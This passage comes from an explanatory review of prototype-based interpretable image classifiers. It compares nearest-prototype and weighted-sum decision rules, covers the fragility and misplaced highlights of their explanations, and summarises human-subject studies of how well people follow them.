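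With a ConvNeXt-tiny network, OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy on birds and 90.3% on cars, compared with 84.2% and 87.8% for the same network with an ordinary linear classifier. When Carretero and colleagues gave each class only one slot, the sum had a single term, so the highest slot score always won. Average accuracy over five datasets was then 1.04 points below the ordinary classifier's, while versions with three, five or ten slots averaged 1.25 points above it. Deciding by one part per class lowered average accuracy by about 2.3 points here, so the larger drop in ProtoPNet on birds is not inevitable.

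OPAL is accurate even though its training caps the probability of the right species at about 2%. The cap arises because its distances lie between 0 and √2 and there are 200 species. A loss with a similar cap, about 1%, was one suspected reason why probability weights without negative reasoning did so badly on birds. Since OPAL trains well under its cap, a low cap alone does not prevent successful training. Ties between similar species are therefore a more likely cause of the failure, although the two networks differ in other ways too.

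The explanations in Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, look even more like a nearest-prototype decision. One rule for images of the gut, for example, classifies a patch as abnormal if its similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high and its similarity to normal prototype 1 is low. The classifier behind the rule uses all the prototypes. It takes features for 196 patches from a network that it does not retrain, and computes the evidence for class c in each patch as

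$$E_c = \frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{k\in P_c} s_k\,\mu_k$$

where $P_c$ is the set of prototypes of class c and $s_k$ is the similarity score. The factor $\mu_k$ measures how well the score fits the best of a few verbal labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". The class with more evidence wins the patch, and an image counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do.

The closest prototype can lose at both steps. Suppose the products $s_k\mu_k$ are 0.9 and 0.2 for two abnormal prototypes and 0.6 and 0.6 for two normal ones. The normal class wins the patch with a mean of 0.60 against 0.55, although the best match is abnormal. The other patches can then outvote this one.

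The verbal labels can also make a patch lose evidence for being abnormal as it moves closer to an abnormal prototype. Suppose "medium" is centred on a similarity of 0.5 and "high" on 0.9, and each label's fit falls steadily to 0 at the centre of the next. A score of 0.5 fits "medium" perfectly and contributes 0.5. A score of 0.7 lies halfway between the two labels, so its fit is only 0.5 and it contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

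Vasilakakis and Iakovidis shorten the rules to a few conditions per class so that people can understand them. They report that scoring the extracted rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly. However, the scores come from the full averages, and the one or two prototypes that a reader sees do not determine them.

In their tests on capsule endoscopy images, averaging was more accurate than a vote among the nearest prototypes. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. With three verbal labels and five prototypes per class, averaging scored 0.778 and the vote scored 0.645. With fifteen prototypes per class, the scores were 0.847 and 0.823. The much smaller gap suggests that a nearest-prototype rule needs enough prototypes to cover the variety within each class.

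## When the similarity score itself cannot be read

Deciding by the nearest prototype removes the output weights from an explanation but not the distance. A reader could check the distances between leaves with a ruler. In a deep network, the distance is between two vectors of perhaps 128 numbers each, and two pictures separated by a small distance may not look alike to a person. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also call their own deep CBC "partially interpretable" at best. They warn that what people see in its prototypes may largely reflect what they expect to see.

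### Alike to the network, alike to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations require the network to score two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They trained ProtoPNets on the CUB bird dataset and found cases where the network scored patches as similar but a person would not, and the reverse.

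One experiment started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it sensibly, such as a bird's-head prototype that matched the bird's head. An optimiser then changed the pixels in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's similarity somewhere else in the photograph and lower it at the original spot. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for a person to notice. Afterwards the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score, and the network still classified the species correctly.

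Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this works by taking 200 correctly classified photographs and trying to move each of the five most similar prototypes. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five moved. The success rate was 99.5% for a network built on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34.

One in five is a lenient criterion, and ordinary photographs do not contain noise designed to mislead. Noise of the same strength aimed at the class prediction reduced both networks' accuracy to zero, so the explanation is no more fragile than the prediction. But in the head-on-stomach cases the prediction stays correct, so the user gets no warning that the explanation is wrong.

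The other experiment involves no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, half of the total, as low-quality JPEG files. The compression is barely visible. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the originals. As a remedy, they trained more networks on photographs that each had a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species. The table gives accuracy in percent.

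| Network | Half the species compressed: same pattern | Half the species compressed: originals | Random compression: same pattern | Random compression: originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The networks had evidently learned that compression marks only one half of the species, but their explanations did not reveal this. For a compressed photograph, the software showed a plausible match between two parts of a bird. For the uncompressed version, which looks the same to a person, that match's score fell sharply and other prototypes often took the top places. The nearest prototype can therefore change because of a difference that people cannot see. A similar problem could arise in a hospital if most scans of one disease came from one machine.

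Random compression made the scores much steadier and lowered accuracy on the original photographs by at most two points compared with ordinary training. Training on adversarial examples, the remedy for the designed noise, cut the success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell much further, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

### Highlights in the wrong place

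Explanations also show where in the photograph a prototype matched. ProtoPNet enlarges the seven-by-seven grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. This assumes that each cell depends on the part of the photograph beneath it. But in the usual networks, a cell can depend on the whole photograph.

Wolf and colleagues proved with a tiny network that the assumption can fail completely. The input is a three-by-three image in which only the top-left pixel is bright. The first layer gives every position the value of its upper-left neighbour, so the bright spot moves to the centre. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other position, which leaves a two-by-two grid with a bright bottom-right cell. When this grid is enlarged to the size of the image, it highlights the bottom-right corner, although only the top-left pixel had any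 effect. The network is contrived, but it shows that the architecture alone does not guarantee that highlights match the pixels that had an effect.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the problem in trained networks. For each test photograph of a bird, they drew the box for the most similar prototype, then used an optimiser to lower that prototype's score by changing only the pixels outside the box. In one example, the score fell by 75%, though it would not have changed if it depended only on the pixels inside the box.

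Sacha and colleagues also recorded how far the box moved, how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, and how much accuracy changed. They measured the box's movement as 1 minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the area they cover together, so two boxes of equal size that overlap by half give 0.67. Of the four kinds of network they tested, ProtoPNet was the most affected on every measure except the movement of the box, and TesNet was the least affected. TesNet stayed robust when they removed the special terms from its training loss, so they attribute its robustness to its similarity function, which projects a patch vector onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance.

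The optimiser searches for the most damaging change, so these results show how much a score can depend on the surroundings, not how much it usually does. Schlinge and colleagues (2025) instead used random noise outside the highlighted region. They also replaced the enlarged grid with a method that traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. Even so, the results were mixed for all the networks they tested. The highlights fitted PIPNet best, while ProtoPNet's scores still depended on wider regions than the highlights showed.

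Even a correctly placed highlight would not show what the prototype stands for. Schlinge and colleagues counted which labelled parts of the bird each prototype's highlight covered across the test photographs. In every network, prototypes were inconsistent in the parts they highlighted, though PIPNet did slightly better. A prototype often seemed to represent one thing in a single photograph but several things across the collection. Someone who learns from one explanation that prototype 12 means "hooked beak" may therefore misread the next explanation that uses it.

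### Which prototype is closest depends on the measure

A winner-takes-all rule compares the scores of different prototypes, which makes sense only if the scores share a scale. Suppose a patch has the latent vector (3, 4), and the network compares it with three prototypes.

| Prototype | Vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 | 24 |
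| 2 | (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 3 | (12, 5) | 9.06 | 0.86 | 56 |

Prototype 1 is nearest to the patch by Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so it is highest for prototype 2, which points in exactly the same direction as the patch. Prototype 3 has the highest dot product because its vector is the longest. A network that picks the highest dot product would therefore choose prototype 3, even though it is the farthest from the patch and has the lowest cosine similarity.

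Cosine similarity removes the advantage of long prototypes by dividing the dot product by both lengths. For vectors scaled to length 1,

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

so the prototype with the highest cosine similarity is also the nearest one by Euclidean distance, once every vector has the same length. The price is that the score ignores length altogether. If a network expresses how distinctly a feature appears through the length of the patch vector, a faint trace of a beak can score as high as a clear one.

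When only the prototypes are scaled to length 1, the lengths of the patch vectors still affect the scores. Suppose one patch vector has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a prototype, and another has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their dot products are 4.5 and 5, so the network matches the prototype to the second patch, even though that patch points 60 degrees away from it.

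Even when the distance is Euclidean, the higher similarity score may not belong to the closer prototype if the scores use separate distance scales, which Saralajew and colleagues call temperatures. In the earlier example, a B leaf scored higher than an A leaf that was three times as close.

Some networks treat each prototype as the centre of a Gaussian distribution, with its own width, and use the probability density as the score. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, note that a wide prototype can still respond fairly strongly at a larger distance. But the density also contains a factor that lowers the peak of a wide distribution:

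$$s = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\sigma^{D}}\; e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here D is the number of dimensions, and the formula assumes the same width in every direction. If prototype 1 has width 1 and prototype 2 has width 5, the exponential alone gives 0.37 and 0.61 for the patch in the table, so prototype 2 wins even though it is 3.5 times as far from the patch. The full density gives 0.059 and 0.004, so prototype 1 wins. In 128 dimensions, a prototype 10% wider than another has a peak about 200,000 times lower. A reader who sees two such scores cannot tell whether they differ because of distance or width.

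Li and colleagues' own prototype goes further by storing a direction and learning which cosine similarity to it should score highest. If training sets this value at 0.5 with a spread of 0.1, the best matches form a ring 60 degrees from the stored direction. A patch that points exactly in the stored direction scores about four millionths of the maximum, so a picture of the stored vector would show something the prototype hardly responds to.

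Putting scores on a common scale need not reduce accuracy. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) compares ProtoPNets that classify birds using Euclidean distance, Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1, or cosine similarity. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Network | Euclidean | Euclidean, length 1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
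| ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| VGG-19 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 73.4 |

The measures in the last two columns rank prototypes identically for any given set of vectors, so the six-point gap for VGG-19 must come from how the networks train, for instance the logarithm that ProtoPNet applies to distances. The results support cosine similarity as a measure, but they do not test a winner-takes-all rule because all these networks end in a linear output layer.

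### Prototypes that are real patches

Designers have tried several ways to bring latent similarity closer to visible similarity. ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with a training patch, so the picture shown for it comes from a real training image. Without this step, readers need some other way to turn the prototype vector into a picture, and that picture can be misleadingly clear.

García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, used a decoder, a network that learns to turn latent vectors back into images. They stacked four layers of prototypes, in which each layer after the first compares the lists of distances from the layer before. The network recognised 98.05% of the MNIST digits. Its first-layer prototypes decoded into clear digits, but those of the third and fourth layers looked almost alike. When they fixed the prototypes of a single-layer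 network at random vectors, accuracy was comparable and the decoded pictures were sharp. The rest of the network had learned to arrange the digits around whatever vectors it received, so a sharp picture doesn't show that the prototype itself learned anything.

The most striking example from García-Cuesta and colleagues shows a problem with output weights. In a network that separated zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy, one prototype decoded into a clear zero, and the 12 test images nearest to it were all zeros. Yet its output weights, converted to probabilities, gave 66% to "other" and 34% to zero. They conclude that pictures of prototypes are not enough to make a model transparent. But latent and visible similarity agreed in this case, and only the weights were inconsistent with them. A nearest-prototype rule that labelled the prototype by its neighbours would have called it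 a zero.

When prototypes are real patches, several can end up as the same patch. Among the most accurate tenth of the cosine ProtoPNets for birds in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, 29% to 39% of the original prototypes remained distinct, compared with 63% to 82% for Euclidean distance. A species that starts with ten prototypes may therefore keep three or four. The duplicates do no harm under the nearest-prototype rule, and the reader has fewer pictures to learn.

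In the networks that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, every prototype was a real training patch. Such a patch shows where the prototype came from, but not why the network places a new patch close to it.

### Training and similarity functions that respect the picture

Other designers change the training so that differences people ignore have little effect in the latent space. PIPNet is trained on pairs of altered pictures for this purpose, and in tests by Schlinge and colleagues its prototypes were the most stable under small changes to the photographs. This kind of training protects against the alterations the designer anticipated, which is also why random compression worked so well against the JPEG problem.

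Sacha and colleagues try to correct the misplaced highlights. During training, their method runs each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalises any difference between the two maps of similarity scores. It also covers random rectangles in half of the training photographs. Robustness improved in all four kinds of network, most in ProtoPNet. The second run made training about 40% longer. The score now depends more on the highlighted region, though the network may still respond to something there that a person would not notice.

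Another option is to compute better highlights without changing how the network is trained. Wolf and colleagues assign each pixel a Shapley value, the average change in the prototype's distance when that pixel joins a set of others, taken over all possible sets. These values add up to the total change in the distance, while those in an enlarged grid do not. Calculating them exactly would take far too long, so they use an approximation. They compared the two kinds of highlight on three datasets, using a measure based on how the output changes when the pixels marked as important are altered. The new highlights scored more than 1,000 times higher in every experiment, which mainly shows how little the enlarged grids had to do with the similarity score.

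Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, in *SIC* (2025), build the property into the network. For any given input x, the whole calculation reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels,

$$f(x) = \sum_i W_i(x)\,x_i$$

and the share of pixel i is $W_i(x)\,x_i$. These shares always add up exactly to the score. The supplement also offers a proof that two networks with identical outputs must give identical shares, but the proof treats the weights as fixed, although they change with the input. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ fits the formula with weights $(x_2, 0)$, which give the whole share to the first pixel, and equally with $(0, x_1)$, which give it to the second. The shares are exact, but the formula alone does not make them unique.

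Wolf, Kavak and colleagues tested SIC on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts a researcher can remove one at a time. The correctness score measures how well the stated importance of each part matches the effect of removing it, with 1 as the best result. SIC scored 0.72 and ProtoPNet 0.24. BagNet, a network without prototypes that classifies small patches separately, scored slightly higher than SIC, at 0.76. But on photographs of 120 dog breeds, BagNet was only 62.3% accurate, compared with 83.5% for SIC and 87.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Confining a network to small patches ties the evidence to its location in the image but greatly reduces accuracy, and SIC avoids most of that loss. SIC's explanations show which pixels raised a similarity score and by how much, but it is as hard as in any deep network to explain why the network gives those pixels their weights.

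### What the nearest prototype still guarantees

Suppose a deep network uses one distance for all prototypes, every prototype is a real training patch, and the nearest one decides the class. We can then truthfully explain a prediction by saying that the network places this patch closer to the input than any other stored patch, and that the patch belongs to species A. These two facts determine the predicted class. They remain true even if the match has moved to the bird's stomach or the network is comparing compression artefacts, because they concern only distances in the latent space and the patch's label. They do not guarantee that the two patches look alike, and people's ratings of such matches are a separate kind of evidence.

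The same doubt about similarity applies to every score that a linear output layer adds up. The ProtoPNets for birds needed more than 200 scores on average to settle a decision. Each score might depend on something the reader can't see, and the reader would have to judge the weights as well. Under the nearest-prototype rule, the reader inspects one pair of pictures, or two with the runner-up. If the pair looks nothing alike, the reader has good reason to distrust the answer. A pair that looks alike is a weaker reason to trust it, since the bird parts in the JPEG experiment also looked alike.

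## Whether people follow one rule more easily than the other

The case for the nearest-prototype rule depends on the plausible assumption that comparing one pair of pictures is easier than reading ten contributions. Saralajew and colleagues argue from the form of the two rules, but experiments are needed to show whether people cope better with one of them. Designers of prototype networks have also claimed that their rule copies the way people think, and psychologists have studied that for decades.

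### Two claims about how people classify

Chen and colleagues write that people explain a difficult image by pointing to parts that are typical of one class or another, and that the "mounting evidence" for each class helps them decide. They give the examples of ornithologists, and of radiologists who compare a suspected tumour with typical ones. This is mainly a claim about how people describe their thinking, which may differ from how they reach a decision.

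*ProtoSolo*, whose network bases each class score on one prototype, claims the opposite, that people typically define a category by a single distinguishing feature, but cites no source. Its measure of "cognitive complexity" counts the prototypes needed to explain a class and involved no human participants.

The claim that a single feature is enough to identify a category is weak in general. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) discusses Eleanor Rosch's finding that natural categories lack defining features. Most birds fly, sing and build nests, but some do none of these. The claim is more plausible when the task is to tell two similar classes apart. Someone who already knows that a bird is either a scarlet or a summer tanager only needs to look at the wings.

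### Averages and remembered examples

Psychologists test ideas of this kind by fitting formulas to the choices people make. In a prototype model, a person remembers one average member of each category. The commentary *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* writes the similarity of an item x to the average P of category A as

$$s_A = e^{-c\,d_A}, \qquad d_A = \sum_m w_m\,|x_m - P_m|$$

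where m runs over the item's features, the attention weights $w_m$ add up to 1, and c sets how fast similarity fades with distance. With two categories, the probability of choosing A is $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$, so people most often choose the category with the nearest average.

In an exemplar model, a person remembers the individual examples and adds up the similarities to all of them. The best-known version is Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model. Its total for category A is

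$$S_A = \sum_{y\in A} e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

This is a linear output layer in which every stored example has weight 1 for its own category and 0 for the others.

The model predicts that people will most often choose the category with the highest total. Several fairly close examples can outweigh a single closer one unless similarity falls steeply with distance. According to *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, the most similar examples contribute most to the total, but several close matches still add more than one does.

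Which model fits better depends on the experiment. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, 71 people learned to associate particular animals with particular scenes and then sorted new animals into categories. The prototype model fitted 41 of them best and the exemplar model 14. The two models fitted one person about equally well, and neither predicted the other 15 reliably better than chance. The researchers had expected memory for the individual animals to matter more. Battleday and colleagues collected more than 500,000 judgments of 10,000 photographs and found that flexible psychological models combined with rich image representations from machine learning captured people's decisions best.

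Researchers also disagree about whether people sum similarities. According to *Is Generalization General?*, Nosofsky's model predicts that people extend a category further as they see more examples of it, because each example adds to the total. A Bayesian theory by Tenenbaum and Griffiths predicts that they narrow it, and experiments have produced both results.

Exemplar models give Chen and colleagues some support, since people's choices often look as if they had added up similarities. But these models add up similarity to whole remembered examples, whereas ProtoPNet adds up similarity to parts. The formulas above also give no stored example its own learned weight. Their adjustable weights apply to features and change the distance, as the learned matrix did in the urine test for adrenal tumours. So even if everyone categorised by summed similarity, that would not justify the unconstrained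 output weights that Saralajew and colleagues criticise. ProtoSolo's claim fits the formulas only in the extreme case where a person attends to only one feature.

None of this shows which explanation people can follow, because the models describe people's choices, and people need not be aware of the calculation behind a choice. For example, someone who recognises a robin at a glance may in effect be adding up its similarity to a hundred remembered robins, even if they could not add up a hundred similarity scores on a page.

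### Working out a small weighted sum

In several experiments, people had to work out what a small linear model would do. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people a form that led them through the arithmetic of three models with two to five inputs. In a second task, they changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer without letting people redo the calculation. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort.

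| Model | Correct answer | Correct after a change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

A third of the participants failed to get the right answer from a weighted sum of at most five terms, even with the multiplications laid out for them. Part of the difficulty may have come from the last step, in which they had to put the total into an exponential formula and check whether the result exceeded 0.5. Checking whether the total was positive would have been enough. Class scores don't need this step, because the reader only has to find the highest one.

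People follow the decision tree by making one comparison after another, so it is more like the nearest-prototype rule than a sum. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs and found that people took longer as the count rose. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only for decision trees. If the similarity scores are given, the five-prototype penguin network from earlier needs four comparisons under the nearest-prototype rule, while its linear layer needs ten multiplications, eight additions and one comparison. For a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, the nearest-prototype rule needs 1,999 operations and the linear layer about 800,000. These counts favour the nearest-prototype rule, but this is an extrapolation because Slack and colleagues did not test that rule.

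Showing people a model's weights can even make the model harder to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and people either saw its weights or did not. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

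Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Their guesses were closest when they saw a model with two weights. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw all eight weights guessed less accurately on average than the other three groups, two of which saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, showed the same pattern.

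People who could see the model's weights also corrected one of its serious mistakes less than people who could not. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, a note that the apartment was unusual essentially eliminated the difference between the two groups, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. A reader busy with ten contributions could similarly overlook that a bird does not resemble any of the prototypes very well.

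Estimating a price is harder in one way than choosing a class, because even a small mistake in the sum makes the estimate wrong. A reader choosing a class can make small mistakes in addition and still choose correctly when one class scores far above the others.

### Longer explanations

The nearest-prototype rule usually gives a shorter explanation, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of length from that of the rule. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied length using lists of if-then rules about the food and medicine that invented aliens need. They recruited 900 people, and 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy,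 perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed and the practice questions had removed the people who found the task hardest.

If a reader has to learn each prototype as a new concept, cutting a list from ten prototypes to two would save more time than you would expect from the number of lines. But a person can look up these rules one at a time, whereas leaving a line out of a weighted sum can change the answer.

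*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested something closer to a linear output layer. The 125 participants looked at photographs of scenes and guessed which of four classes a network had predicted. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see, such as a bed or a stove, and software immediately added up their weights for each class. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead.

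| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Network's class found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weighted concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 weighted concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 weighted concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per class | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the class with the highest total, based on the boxes people ticked, was the right one. The software did all the arithmetic, so the errors came from failing to recognise what was in the picture. The example group took less time and was nearly as accurate. With about 31 people per group and large differences between individuals, a gap of three to five points could easily be due to chance. The example group did not apply a nearest-prototype rule either, because nobody told them that the single closest image determines the class.

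When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to weigh an explanation's length against its correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

### People and prototype networks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to test ProtoPNet on people. It reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the main task, people saw a bird photograph with explanations for four possible species, without the species names, and picked the one they thought was correct. When the network was right, people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People who saw a simple heat map from another method, GradCAM, chose correctly 71.2% of the time.

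In a second task, people judged one prediction at a time. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. Their ratings of how alike the paired patches looked were not significantly related to ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

These results provide little evidence about how easily people follow the weighted sum, because Kim and colleagues left it out. After pilot studies, they removed most of the technical details and showed mainly the matched pairs of patches. They describe the full explanation, with ten prototypes, source images, heat maps, scores and weights, as one of the most complex. Their need to simplify it is mild evidence that the full list is hard to follow.

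BagNet, another network in the study, classifies small patches separately, adds up the evidence in a heat map for each class, and predicts the class with the highest sum. Participants only had to find the reddest of four maps to name the network's answer, but they did so in just 50.4% of cases when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. So people may understand that the largest total wins and still be unable to see which total is largest. Printing the totals would solve that problem, but it wouldn't show where they came from.

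ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, but did no better than chance when they judged ProtoTree's own predictions. They understood the rule but had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the picture. The nearest-prototype rule is also simple, but readers have to make the same judgment to follow it.

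In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised *HIVE* for hiding the similarity scores and grouping the prototypes by class, which is not how such networks decide. They ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk with pictures of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. People first judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the animal or car, and then whether the prototype and the patch it matched showed the same thing.

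In the third experiment, participants guessed which class the network had chosen. For each of 607 explanations, a participant saw the ten most similar prototypes in order, each with a class number and its score as a percentage of the highest. The table includes two variants of ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet has prototypes that can change shape, and SPARROW trains its prototypes to be distinct and narrow in meaning.

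| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Pairs judged alike | Network's class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The last column appears to be the best evidence that people can follow a linear output layer. All five networks add up similarity scores, and for four of them people named the class at least 85% of the time.

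Three features of the design weaken this reading. Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone gave the same class as the full network, so participants never saw the explanations that leave out decisive evidence. For ProtoPool, only 12% of the decisions on birds stayed the same when ten prototypes were used, and 39% when 100 of its 202 were used. Participants also saw no output weights. Finally, they read in the instructions that the AI goes by how "similar and frequent" the prototypes are, which describes a vote better than a weighted sum.

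A participant could therefore do well by naming the class number that appeared most often, without looking at the pictures. That would explain how people guessed ProtoPNet's class in 96% of cases although they found only 40% of its pairs alike. It would also fit ProtoPool's low score, because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers, which made the most frequent one harder to find. Naming the class of the top prototype may have worked just as well. Davoodi and colleagues have published their data, so it may be possible to check how often that class was the network's answer.

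Davoodi and colleagues also noticed a drawback of having very few prototypes. With one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal, TesNet was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes looked very unlike the patches they matched. To be classified correctly, an input only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others, so even a poor match can be enough. A designer who cuts prototypes to shorten the explanation may therefore make the one remaining comparison less convincing.

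Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test the prototypes rather than the rule. In *EPIC* (2025), people saw an image with explanations for the network's two most activated classes and told the two apart better than chance. Participants in *ProDG* (2026) also had to choose which explanation better matched an image, and did significantly better than chance on ImageNet photographs. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people which of four regions in a new image the network had matched to a prototype. This tests whether people understand what a prototype represents, which matters under either rule.

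*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared giving people prototypes with giving them no explanation. Two groups of 25 people rated how safely a program drove a simulated racing car. When the program failed in unfamiliar situations, the group with prototypes rated its safety more accurately, while the other group tended to overestimate it.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

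Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested a true nearest-prototype classifier and a list of weights in the same experiment. Their prototype network scores each class by its most similar prototype and measures similarity the same way for every prototype, so it always predicts the class of the nearest one. Participants saw that prototype and the features that contributed most to the match. The list of weights came from LIME, which approximates an ordinary neural network near one input by a weighted sum of five features. Participants saw the weights and their total.

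Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics predicted a classifier's output for film reviews or for records of people's income, first without explanations and then with them. In one test the inputs were new. In the other, they were altered versions of inputs whose explanations the students could see. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once the students had the explanations, with the 95% margin of error. The first two rows and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

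| Answers | Weighted sum (LIME) | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Income records | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Film reviews | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| New inputs | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 |
| Altered inputs | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |

These results don't show that either explanation beat the other. The weighted sum clearly helped with income records, and the nearest prototype clearly helped with altered inputs, but the gap between the two explanations was 9.6 points for income records and 4.3 for altered inputs. Combining the margins of error gives roughly ±13 points for each gap.

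In one of the failures, the explanation for a favourable film review gave another favourable review as the nearest prototype but highlighted no words, because none was important enough. Participants knew which example had decided the class but not why it was the nearest, so they could not tell whether a change of wording would matter.

People's ratings of the explanations can't replace such tests. For income records, participants rated LIME 5.4 out of 7 on average and the prototypes 4.2, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

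The comparison changes more than the decision rule, because the two explanations belong to different classifiers and LIME's weights apply to input features rather than similarity scores. None of the studies described above changes only the decision rule while keeping the prototypes and their scores fixed, though such a study may exist.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to build. One network would supply the pictures and similarity scores, and each group of participants would learn a different rule for turning those scores into a class. The test must include images on which the rules disagree, because on the others a participant can apply the wrong rule and still be right. The second penguin image from earlier would work well, because the nearest-prototype rule gives "royal" and the weighted sum gives "emperor".

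To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the explanation's length, an experiment would have to show some people in the nearest-prototype group a list of ten prototypes too, even though they need only the first. It would also need two weighted-sum groups, one with equal weights and one with trained weights. If both groups did equally badly, the difficulty would be adding up many scores, and constraining the weights would not help much. If only the group with trained weights struggled, that would support Saralajew and colleagues' narrower complaint about the weights.
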